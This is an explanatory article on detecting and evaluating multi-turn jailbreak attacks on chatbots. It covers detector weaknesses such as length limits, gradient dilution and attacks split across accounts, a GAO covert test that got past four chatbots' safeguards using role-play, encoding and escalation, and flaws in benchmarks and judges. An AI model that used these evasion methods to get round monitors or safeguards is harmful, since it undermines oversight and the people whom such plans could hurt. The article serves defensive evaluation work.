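The comparison with Claude is less even because Hu and colleagues trained their detector on several of the attack strategies in the test, including gradual escalation and a single hostile message inserted late in a harmless conversation. They removed test conversations that repeated training conversations or shared their opening or closing messages, but the two sets still have strategies in common. Claude had no such training on their data. Using a new strategy would better test whether the detector has learned to recognise attacks in general.

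Attackers could also exploit its length limits. It keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about twelve turns, so it would miss a persona the attacker set up earlier. It also cuts off each message after 256 tokens, so it could miss a request that comes later in the message.

In real traffic, most flags would be false because attacks would be much rarer than in the test set, where they make up 41.7% of the conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack and the detector kept the same recall and false-positive rate, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a slower check, but it rules out automatic suspension.

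### Where methods for single messages fail

Some detectors use a model's internal signals instead of a separate classifier. They need access to the model's parameters, and researchers developed many of them on single prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one of these detectors, GradSafe, works on dialogue.

GradSafe calculates a gradient for each request, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new request by how closely its gradient matches that direction. Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to a sliding window of one or more user messages and used the highest window score for the conversation.

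AUC measures performance as the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With windows of three messages, the 537 human-written attacks from the Scale AI collection gave an AUC of 0.98 against artificial harmless conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel. Against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, the AUC was only 0.76.

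The threshold transferred even worse, flagging 8.7% of the artificial conversations but 90.9% of the real ones. Sheta and colleagues deliberately kept some WildChat conversations that contained jailbreak templates, so a few of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct. But there were more than 1,800 flags, and they could not all be correct unless nearly all the sample was mislabelled.

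The next table shows AUC against the WildChat conversations. The escalating attacks are 149 automated Crescendo conversations that succeeded against Llama.

| Text scored at once | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Escalating attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user messages | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

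With Llama, adding context made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the harmful direction. With Qwen, no setting worked well, but using all the messages worked slightly better, which dilution doesn't explain.

The result for escalating attacks is the most worrying, because an AUC of 0.31 means the detector usually rated a successful attack as safer than an ordinary conversation. These attacks used polite, formal questions, while real users are often emotional or blunt. The harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector did not read.

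Hu and colleagues did find that context helps, but it helps only a detector that can separate the relevant text from the rest. GradSafe compares one blended signal with a fixed direction that it learned from single prompts. The two-level detector learned from whole conversations which messages to weigh heavily, and it reads all of the model's replies except the last.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google, January 2026) reports a similar problem with activation probes, which generalised poorly to long inputs when trained on short ones. One remedy was to take the maximum over tokens instead of the average, so that a short harmful passage can set the score however much harmless text surrounds it. This largely dealt with length, but handling other changes, such as multi-turn conversations and new jailbreaks, also required varied training data.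 The researchers tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, so the results may not carry over to other subjects.

Taking the maximum score makes a long harmless conversation more likely to be flagged, because it has more chances to produce one high score. Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that depend on length, but their reason is that a longer history dilutes the signal more.

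### Whether the alarm comes in time

Recall counts an attack as caught even if the alarm comes after the harmful reply. Hu and colleagues define the time of the alarm as the first turn at which the risk score crosses the threshold:

$$\hat{t} = \min\{t : p_t \geq \tau\}$$

Here $p_t$ is the estimated probability of an attack after turn $t$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. They note that an earlier alarm is better, but they measured their 92.1% recall by judging each conversation once, at the last user message. By then, the model may already have given the attacker what they wanted.

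In the secret-word game, the damage grows with each answer. If the detector stops the ninth reply, the player has eight answers and 16 of the 4,096 words remain. If it stops the fourth, 512 remain. Both count as one detected attack, but a player with 16 candidates can simply guess. In other attacks, nothing useful appears until the last reply, so a detector that stops only that reply prevents nearly all the harm.

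Raising an alarm earlier means deciding on less evidence. With the independent turns described above, a detector that blocks after three suspicious turns acts when the probability of an attack is only 6%. Checking after every turn also creates more chances for a false alarm. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations at each check would interrupt about 5% of those that last ten turns, if its errors were independent. Hu and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.8% with one check per conversation, so the rate could be higher if the detector checked after every turn.

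One compromise is to respond more strongly as the evidence grows. The system could send a low-scoring conversation to a slower detector or tell the model to answer only in general terms, and block only at a high score. Another option is to look for the first turn that would enable harm. TurnGate, a detector that Guida and colleagues discuss, tries to block that turn by checking the proposed reply together with the conversation history. This lets harmless early turns continue, but the system has to generate each reply before checking it.

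### The GAO's covert test

A test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gives an example of late action. In spring 2026, GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released on 18 November 2026, found that all four provided information that could help someone plan an attack. Investigators tested two platforms on a mass-casualty bombing and two on an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

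The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, but GAO's investigators got past those safeguards with common techniques. These included role-play, encoding, disguising a request as legitimate, and escalating in small steps, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). GAO withheld the prompts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO ran the tests without the developers' knowledge.

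Some platforms responded after the investigators already had the information. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that both platforms in the electrical-grid scenario later removed information.

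Removing a reply from the history doesn't help if the user has already read or copied it. A suspension can prevent the next step of a plan, so it is more useful while the user is still working. Several hours should be enough for a system to review earlier conversations and act before the plan is complete. The test doesn't show how often providers manage this, because it covered only four platforms and investigators may behave differently from real attackers.

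The companies raised several objections. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over internet searches. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms.

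OpenAI argued that the report did not clearly separate ChatGPT's contributions from outside research and the investigators' own material. The investigators did use other sources to assemble the plans, so the objection affects how much help can be attributed to the chatbot. GAO pointed to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided usable information. It called the plans "largely viable", although some contained errors such as inaccurate maps.

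Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also said that their safeguards had improved since the tests. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses, this time on GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. The GAO report describes no outside verification of this result. OpenAI's replay, like Uchibeke's, used fixed messages, so it probably overstates how much harder the newer model is to attack.

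In a statement quoted in *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (Tom's Guide, 2026), OpenAI said it also relies on monitoring, human review and enforcement. These measures can cover more than one conversation, but the GAO test did not measure them separately.

### Attacks split across sessions and accounts

None of the detectors above can recognise an attack if the conversation contains too little of it. This can happen when criminals like those in the Cisco Talos logs split a job across several conversations. The provider has to link those conversations to detect the attack.

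Providers usually link conversations by account. They can store a summary or a risk score for each conversation and combine these over time, as in Anthropic's account review. The arithmetic is the same as for combining turns. Six conversations that are each weak evidence could together justify a human review, provided they don't just show the same innocent habit six times.

False alarms accumulate as well. Suppose a detector has a false-positive rate of 2.8% per conversation and a harmless user has 50 conversations. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be about 76%, so reviewing every flagged account would mean reviewing most regular users. Requiring five flags would reduce the chance to about 1%. But a crime novelist's conversations resemble one another, so a detector that wrongly flags one may flag many, and counting flags would then mostly identify people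 with unusual interests.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) tests monitors on question-answering, image-generation and agent tasks that an attacker has divided into harmless-looking parts. The monitor judges each new part together with the earlier ones. With a carefully written prompt, a small and inexpensive model stopped 93% of the attacks, and it still worked when the researchers mixed unrelated tasks into the sequence.

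In that test, the monitor received all the parts as one sequence. A provider would first have to find them among everything else a user had asked, possibly over several weeks. The result shows that a cheap model can often recognise a divided task when it is given all the parts, which is much easier than finding them.

An attacker who opens several accounts makes this harder. The provider could try to link the accounts by comparing payment details, network addresses or the timing and content of requests. But families, schools and offices share network addresses, and thousands of students may ask the same questions in the week before an exam. Linking accounts wrongly could make harmless requests from different people look like one attack. Comparing accounts won't help if the attacker sends each part of the attack to a different company, unless the companies share user data.

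Conversation text takes little storage space. Conversations in the test set used by Hu and colleagues averaged 1,962 tokens. At about four characters per token, a million such conversations would take up roughly 8 gigabytes. Storing the detector's numerical summaries instead would take more space, because each message needs 768 numbers at four bytes each, or about 3 kilobytes, and the average conversation had nine messages.

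The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback. Detecting a plan carried out over two months requires keeping two months of records, including those of the many users who have done nothing wrong. The longer a provider keeps them, the more a data breach could expose. Keeping only a running risk score for each account would expose much less, but a reviewer could not check why a score was high, and a suspended user would have little basis for an appeal. If business customers hold the logs themselves, as in Anthropic's arrangement with large banks, the provider stores less, but searching for attacks spread across several customers would require access to each customer's logs.

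## Testing and comparing detectors

Published scores for detectors are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own attacks, harmless conversations and threshold. Comparing detectors fairly requires running them all on the same data, and choosing that data takes most of the effort.

### The test procedure

The tester first chooses a unit, which can be a message, a conversation or an account, and uses it for both recall and the false-positive rate. The tester also decides whether a refused attempt counts as an attack. Hu and colleagues kept each dataset's own rule, and they note that some datasets label every attempt as an attack while others label only the successful ones. Their detector's 92.1% recall may therefore mix two definitions of an attack.

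Next, the tester collects attacks in separate groups, by technique family and by whether they take one turn or several. Each group has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the detector's recall. If a detector catches 90 of 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%, but if it catches 18 of 20, the interval widens to about 70% to 97%. Near-copies of the same attack add little information. According to *MultiBreak*, one collection of 2,037 multi-turn conversations contains only 1,078 distinct harmful requests.

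Each group of attacks then needs harmless conversations that resemble it in subject, length and style. For role-play, these would include companion chats, villains in fiction and guessing games. The number of harmless conversations also matters, because a detector that raises no false alarms in $n$ of them could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about $3/n$. Corll had no false alarms in 60 harmless conversations that each contained one suspicious message, which is consistent with a rate of up to 5%.

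The tester sets the threshold on separate data and then keeps it fixed, because an operator can't choose a new one for each kind of attack. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, takes its threshold from one collection of 662 prompts and uses it unchanged for jailbreaks, for instructions hidden in documents, and for 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.

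Finally, the tester reports each group separately. The table shows why, using Fomin's results for two filters from Meta.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks flagged | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information flagged | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% |

On a test set with four harmful requests for every jailbreak, Llama Guard would catch 84% of the total and Prompt Guard 39%. With four jailbreaks for every harmful request, Llama Guard would catch 43% and Prompt Guard 46%. A single overall score would therefore depend mostly on the mix of attacks the tester chose.

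### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a message filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one message in a harmless 20-turn conversation is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

False alarms usually cluster, because a filter that wrongly flags one scene of a war novel will probably wrongly flag the next. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of messages, and each conversation has 20 messages. The share of conversations with a false alarm could be as low as 0.5%, if the filter flags every message in a few conversations and none in the rest, or as high as 10%, if no conversation has more than one false alarm. The tester can find the real figure by counting the conversations that have at least one.

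A false alarm does less harm if the system refuses only the flagged message, because the user loses one reply and can continue. If the system ends the conversation instead, it could cut off almost one in ten long harmless conversations.

Now suppose a conversation-level detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of correct alarms is

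$$\frac{90}{90+999} \approx 8\%$$

The same detector would look much better on a test set with more attacks.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

Corll reports that 81.5% of his detector's flags were correct on a test set in which 5.5% of conversations were attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 7% of its flags would be correct.

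If the provider blocks every flagged conversation in the worked example, it interrupts 11 harmless conversations for each attack it stops. That may be acceptable for a filter that covers only biological weapons, but few products could justify it for mild rule-breaking. Showing a warning or telling the model to answer in general terms disrupts honest users less, though a determined attacker may ignore the warning or work around the vaguer answer.

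Human review is limited by staff time. On a service with a million conversations a day, the detector would raise 10,890 alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 907 hours, or about 113 people working eight-hour days.

A slower automatic check of the flagged conversations can reduce the review load. If it confirms 90% of the correctly flagged attacks and only 2% of the false alarms, 81 attacks and 20 harmless conversations remain flagged out of every 100,000 conversations. About 80% of the remaining alarms are correct, and a service with a million conversations a day needs about 84 hours of review a day. However, overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. The tester should measure the 2% rate on the first detector's false alarms, because these are harder to tell from attacks than ordinary conversations are.

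### How test data can inflate a score

Researchers often take attacks from one collection and harmless text from another. A classifier can then score well by recognising which collection a text came from, for example by treating everything formatted like a company email as harmless.

Fomin measured this effect with probes on a model's activations, using 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. In the usual test, which splits each dataset between training and testing, the AUC was 0.996. Fomin then left one whole dataset out of training, tested on it, and repeated this for every dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. For a collection of ordinary Enron emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, although the two figures come from different samples.

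Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing a prompt's source was enough to tell whether it was an attack. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. The problem also affected datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. On one that was half attacks, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. A good test therefore includes both kinds in every dataset and also leaves whole datasets out of training. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap in accuracy.

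Synthetic conversations can be too regular. When Corll raised his formula's weight on the fraction of matching messages from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. This happened because many of his constructed attacks had a match in every message and the same highest score, 0.3, so they all reached the threshold of 0.7 at once ($0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$). Real attackers vary more, so a small change in the formula would probably affect recall less.

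Templates can leak from training data into test data. RedQueen, a set of multi-turn attacks, uses 40 templates to turn 1,400 harmful requests into 56,000 conversations. A random split would almost certainly put every template in both the training and test sets, and a detector could then pass the test by memorizing the templates. Testers can prevent this by keeping all conversations from one template in the same set.

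Length can also reveal whether a conversation is an attack. If every attack in a test set has at least ten turns and every harmless chat has fewer, a program that only counts turns will get a perfect score. A simple check is to train a classifier on length alone. If its AUC is well above 0.5, the tester should match the lengths of the two groups and rerun the test.

Some test sets also contain mistaken labels. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the forbidden questions that Chu and colleagues wrote from providers' policies. They found that only one of the ten questions on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A detector that correctly lets such questions through would be scored as missing attacks.

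### Faults in two conversation datasets

Hu and colleagues' test set has some of these faults. None of its named sources supplies both attacks and harmless conversations. The researchers generated 3,211 of the 5,856 attacks (55%) but 1,246 of the 8,182 harmless conversations (15%), so a detector could identify attacks partly by the style of the generated text.

The detector wrongly flagged about 231 harmless conversations in total, so it can't have treated all 1,246 generated ones as attacks. But if every false alarm fell on that group, the false-positive rate there would be 18.5%, compared with 2.8% overall. Hu and colleagues report only the combined rate. An operator would also want the rate for the generated conversations, because the researchers designed most of them to resemble attacks.

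The researchers took more care to prevent leaks between training and test data and to control for conversation length. However, they removed only exact duplicates, so a template with one changed word in each message could pass. This matters because 802 of the test attacks come from RedQueen. They list the attack strategies in the training data but not their sources, so it is unclear whether the detector had already trained on the same templates. To reduce the influence of length, they added 278 long harmless conversations, with up to 102 messages each. They report no test of a classifier that uses length alone.

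Corll's dataset has a similar split, with nearly all the harmless conversations from WildChat and nearly all the attack sentences from WildJailbreak. His detector uses a fixed list of phrases, so it is less likely than a trained classifier to pick up incidental differences in style. A bigger concern is that he kept only WildChat conversations in which every turn was labeled "non-toxic". This probably removed many harmless conversations with violent stories or rude characters, which are the ones most likely to set off a detector. His false-positive rate of 1.20% could therefore underestimate the rate on a service whose users write a lot of fiction.

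### How the judge changes the result

A test of a complete system also needs a judge, because an attack that gets past the detector may still fail to produce anything harmful. Researchers usually use a language model as the judge.

*MT-JailBench* shows how much the choice matters. It tested five multi-turn attack methods on 159 harmful goals, first giving each method its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, and the kind of judge its inventors had used. It then counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed. A separate comparison limited every method to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The table shows success rates against GPT-4o.

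| Attack method | Own judge, original settings | Three judges agree, original settings | Own judge, limited settings | Three judges agree, limited settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 79.3% | 17.6% |

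Chain of Attack ranks first in the first column of results and Crescendo ranks fourth, but Crescendo ranks first in the last column. Most of Foot-In-The-Door's apparent success depended on its judge, while ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget. A developer who tests a detector against the "strongest" attack could therefore choose a different attack depending on the judge.

Requiring three judges to agree is a stricter rule, but it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. If each judge recognised 90% of real violations and their errors were independent, all three would recognise only 73% of them. The last column may therefore understate some methods' results.

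Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect a success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, $r$ the fraction of real violations that the judge recognises, and $f$ the fraction of other replies that it wrongly counts as violations. The expected measured rate is

$$A = r\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge has $r = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the first system's replies, and $r = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ on the second's, so the first appears to have a success rate of 46% and the second 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. If people have checked enough replies from each system to estimate $r$ and $f$, the tester can recover the true rate from $\alpha = (A-f)/(r-f)$.

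Detectors create the same risk, because a filter may change which kinds of replies remain. For example, it may stop the obvious violations and leave the ambiguous ones, on which the judge makes more mistakes. The tester should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately with and without the filter.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. One judge had already flagged all these replies as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 of them (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts are clear.) On a balanced sample of the replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

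This result applies to difficult cases, because the sample left out every reply that the first judge had labeled safe, including the plain refusals that most judges would classify correctly. The human labels also measured whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work. The finding still matters for attack tests, because a search for successful attacks tends to collect replies that the judge misclassifies. One method in the study makes up to 10,000 tries per request, so even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can produce false successes.

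Many tries can also produce real successes without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions unchanged to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different judges. Comparing the jailbreak with a single plain request would have made it look far more effective.

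Newer judges still give conflicting verdicts. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending against multi-turn attacks, found that different judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated and conflicted on a substantial fraction of individual replies. It therefore reports results under several judges. There is less need for a language model to judge the outcome when a program can check it directly, as in Uchibeke's payment tests.

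The judge should also be independent of the detector. If the same model filters replies and judges them with the same threshold, it will block every reply it would count as a violation, so the measured attack success rate will be zero even if many harmful replies get through. *MultiBreak* has a related problem because it used Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini both to select successful attacks for the benchmark and to score the final results. Some conversations may have entered the benchmark because those two models mistakenly judged the attacks successful, which would raise the reported success rates.

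### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers can respond to a block by rewording the message, trying another technique or breaking the request into smaller parts, but the attacks in a fixed test stay the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues more generally that fixed tests overstate how well defences work against attackers who adapt to them.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances, but they also give the provider more warning. A detector with 95% recall would flag nine or ten out of ten attempts on average, which might be enough for the provider to suspend the account. A test of the detector alone doesn't measure the protection that suspensions add.

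Fomin points out that testing a detector on whole datasets left out of its training measures how it handles unfamiliar data, not how it handles someone trying to evade it. In an adaptive test, attackers use the complete system, see its responses and try again within a fixed budget. The tester then reports the attackers' success by number of attempts.

The tester should run the harmless conversations through the same version of the system that faced the attacks. Otherwise, a developer could resist every attack by blocking almost everything. If the developer later trains the detector on the attacks people found, those attacks become another fixed test, and the tester needs fresh attempts to measure the new version.

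### A checklist for reading a detection claim

- Do recall and the false-positive rate refer to messages, conversations or accounts? Does a refused attempt count as an attack?
- What fraction of the test set was attacks? How many alarms would be correct at the rate expected in real use?
- Are there separate results for role-play, for other technique families, and for single-turn and multi-turn attacks?
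- Which harmless conversations did the test include? How many were fiction, companion chats or discussions of sensitive subjects, and what was the false-positive rate for those groups?
- Did the attacks and the harmless conversations come from different sources? Did the developer test on a source that was absent from training?
- Could a program do well just by recognising templates or counting turns?
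- Did the developer choose the threshold before looking at the test results?
- Who judged whether an attack succeeded, and how often did people agree with that judge on replies from this system?
- Did the alarm come before the harmful reply?
- Could attackers see the system's responses and try again? How many attempts did they have?
- Who ran the test, and can anyone else repeat it?
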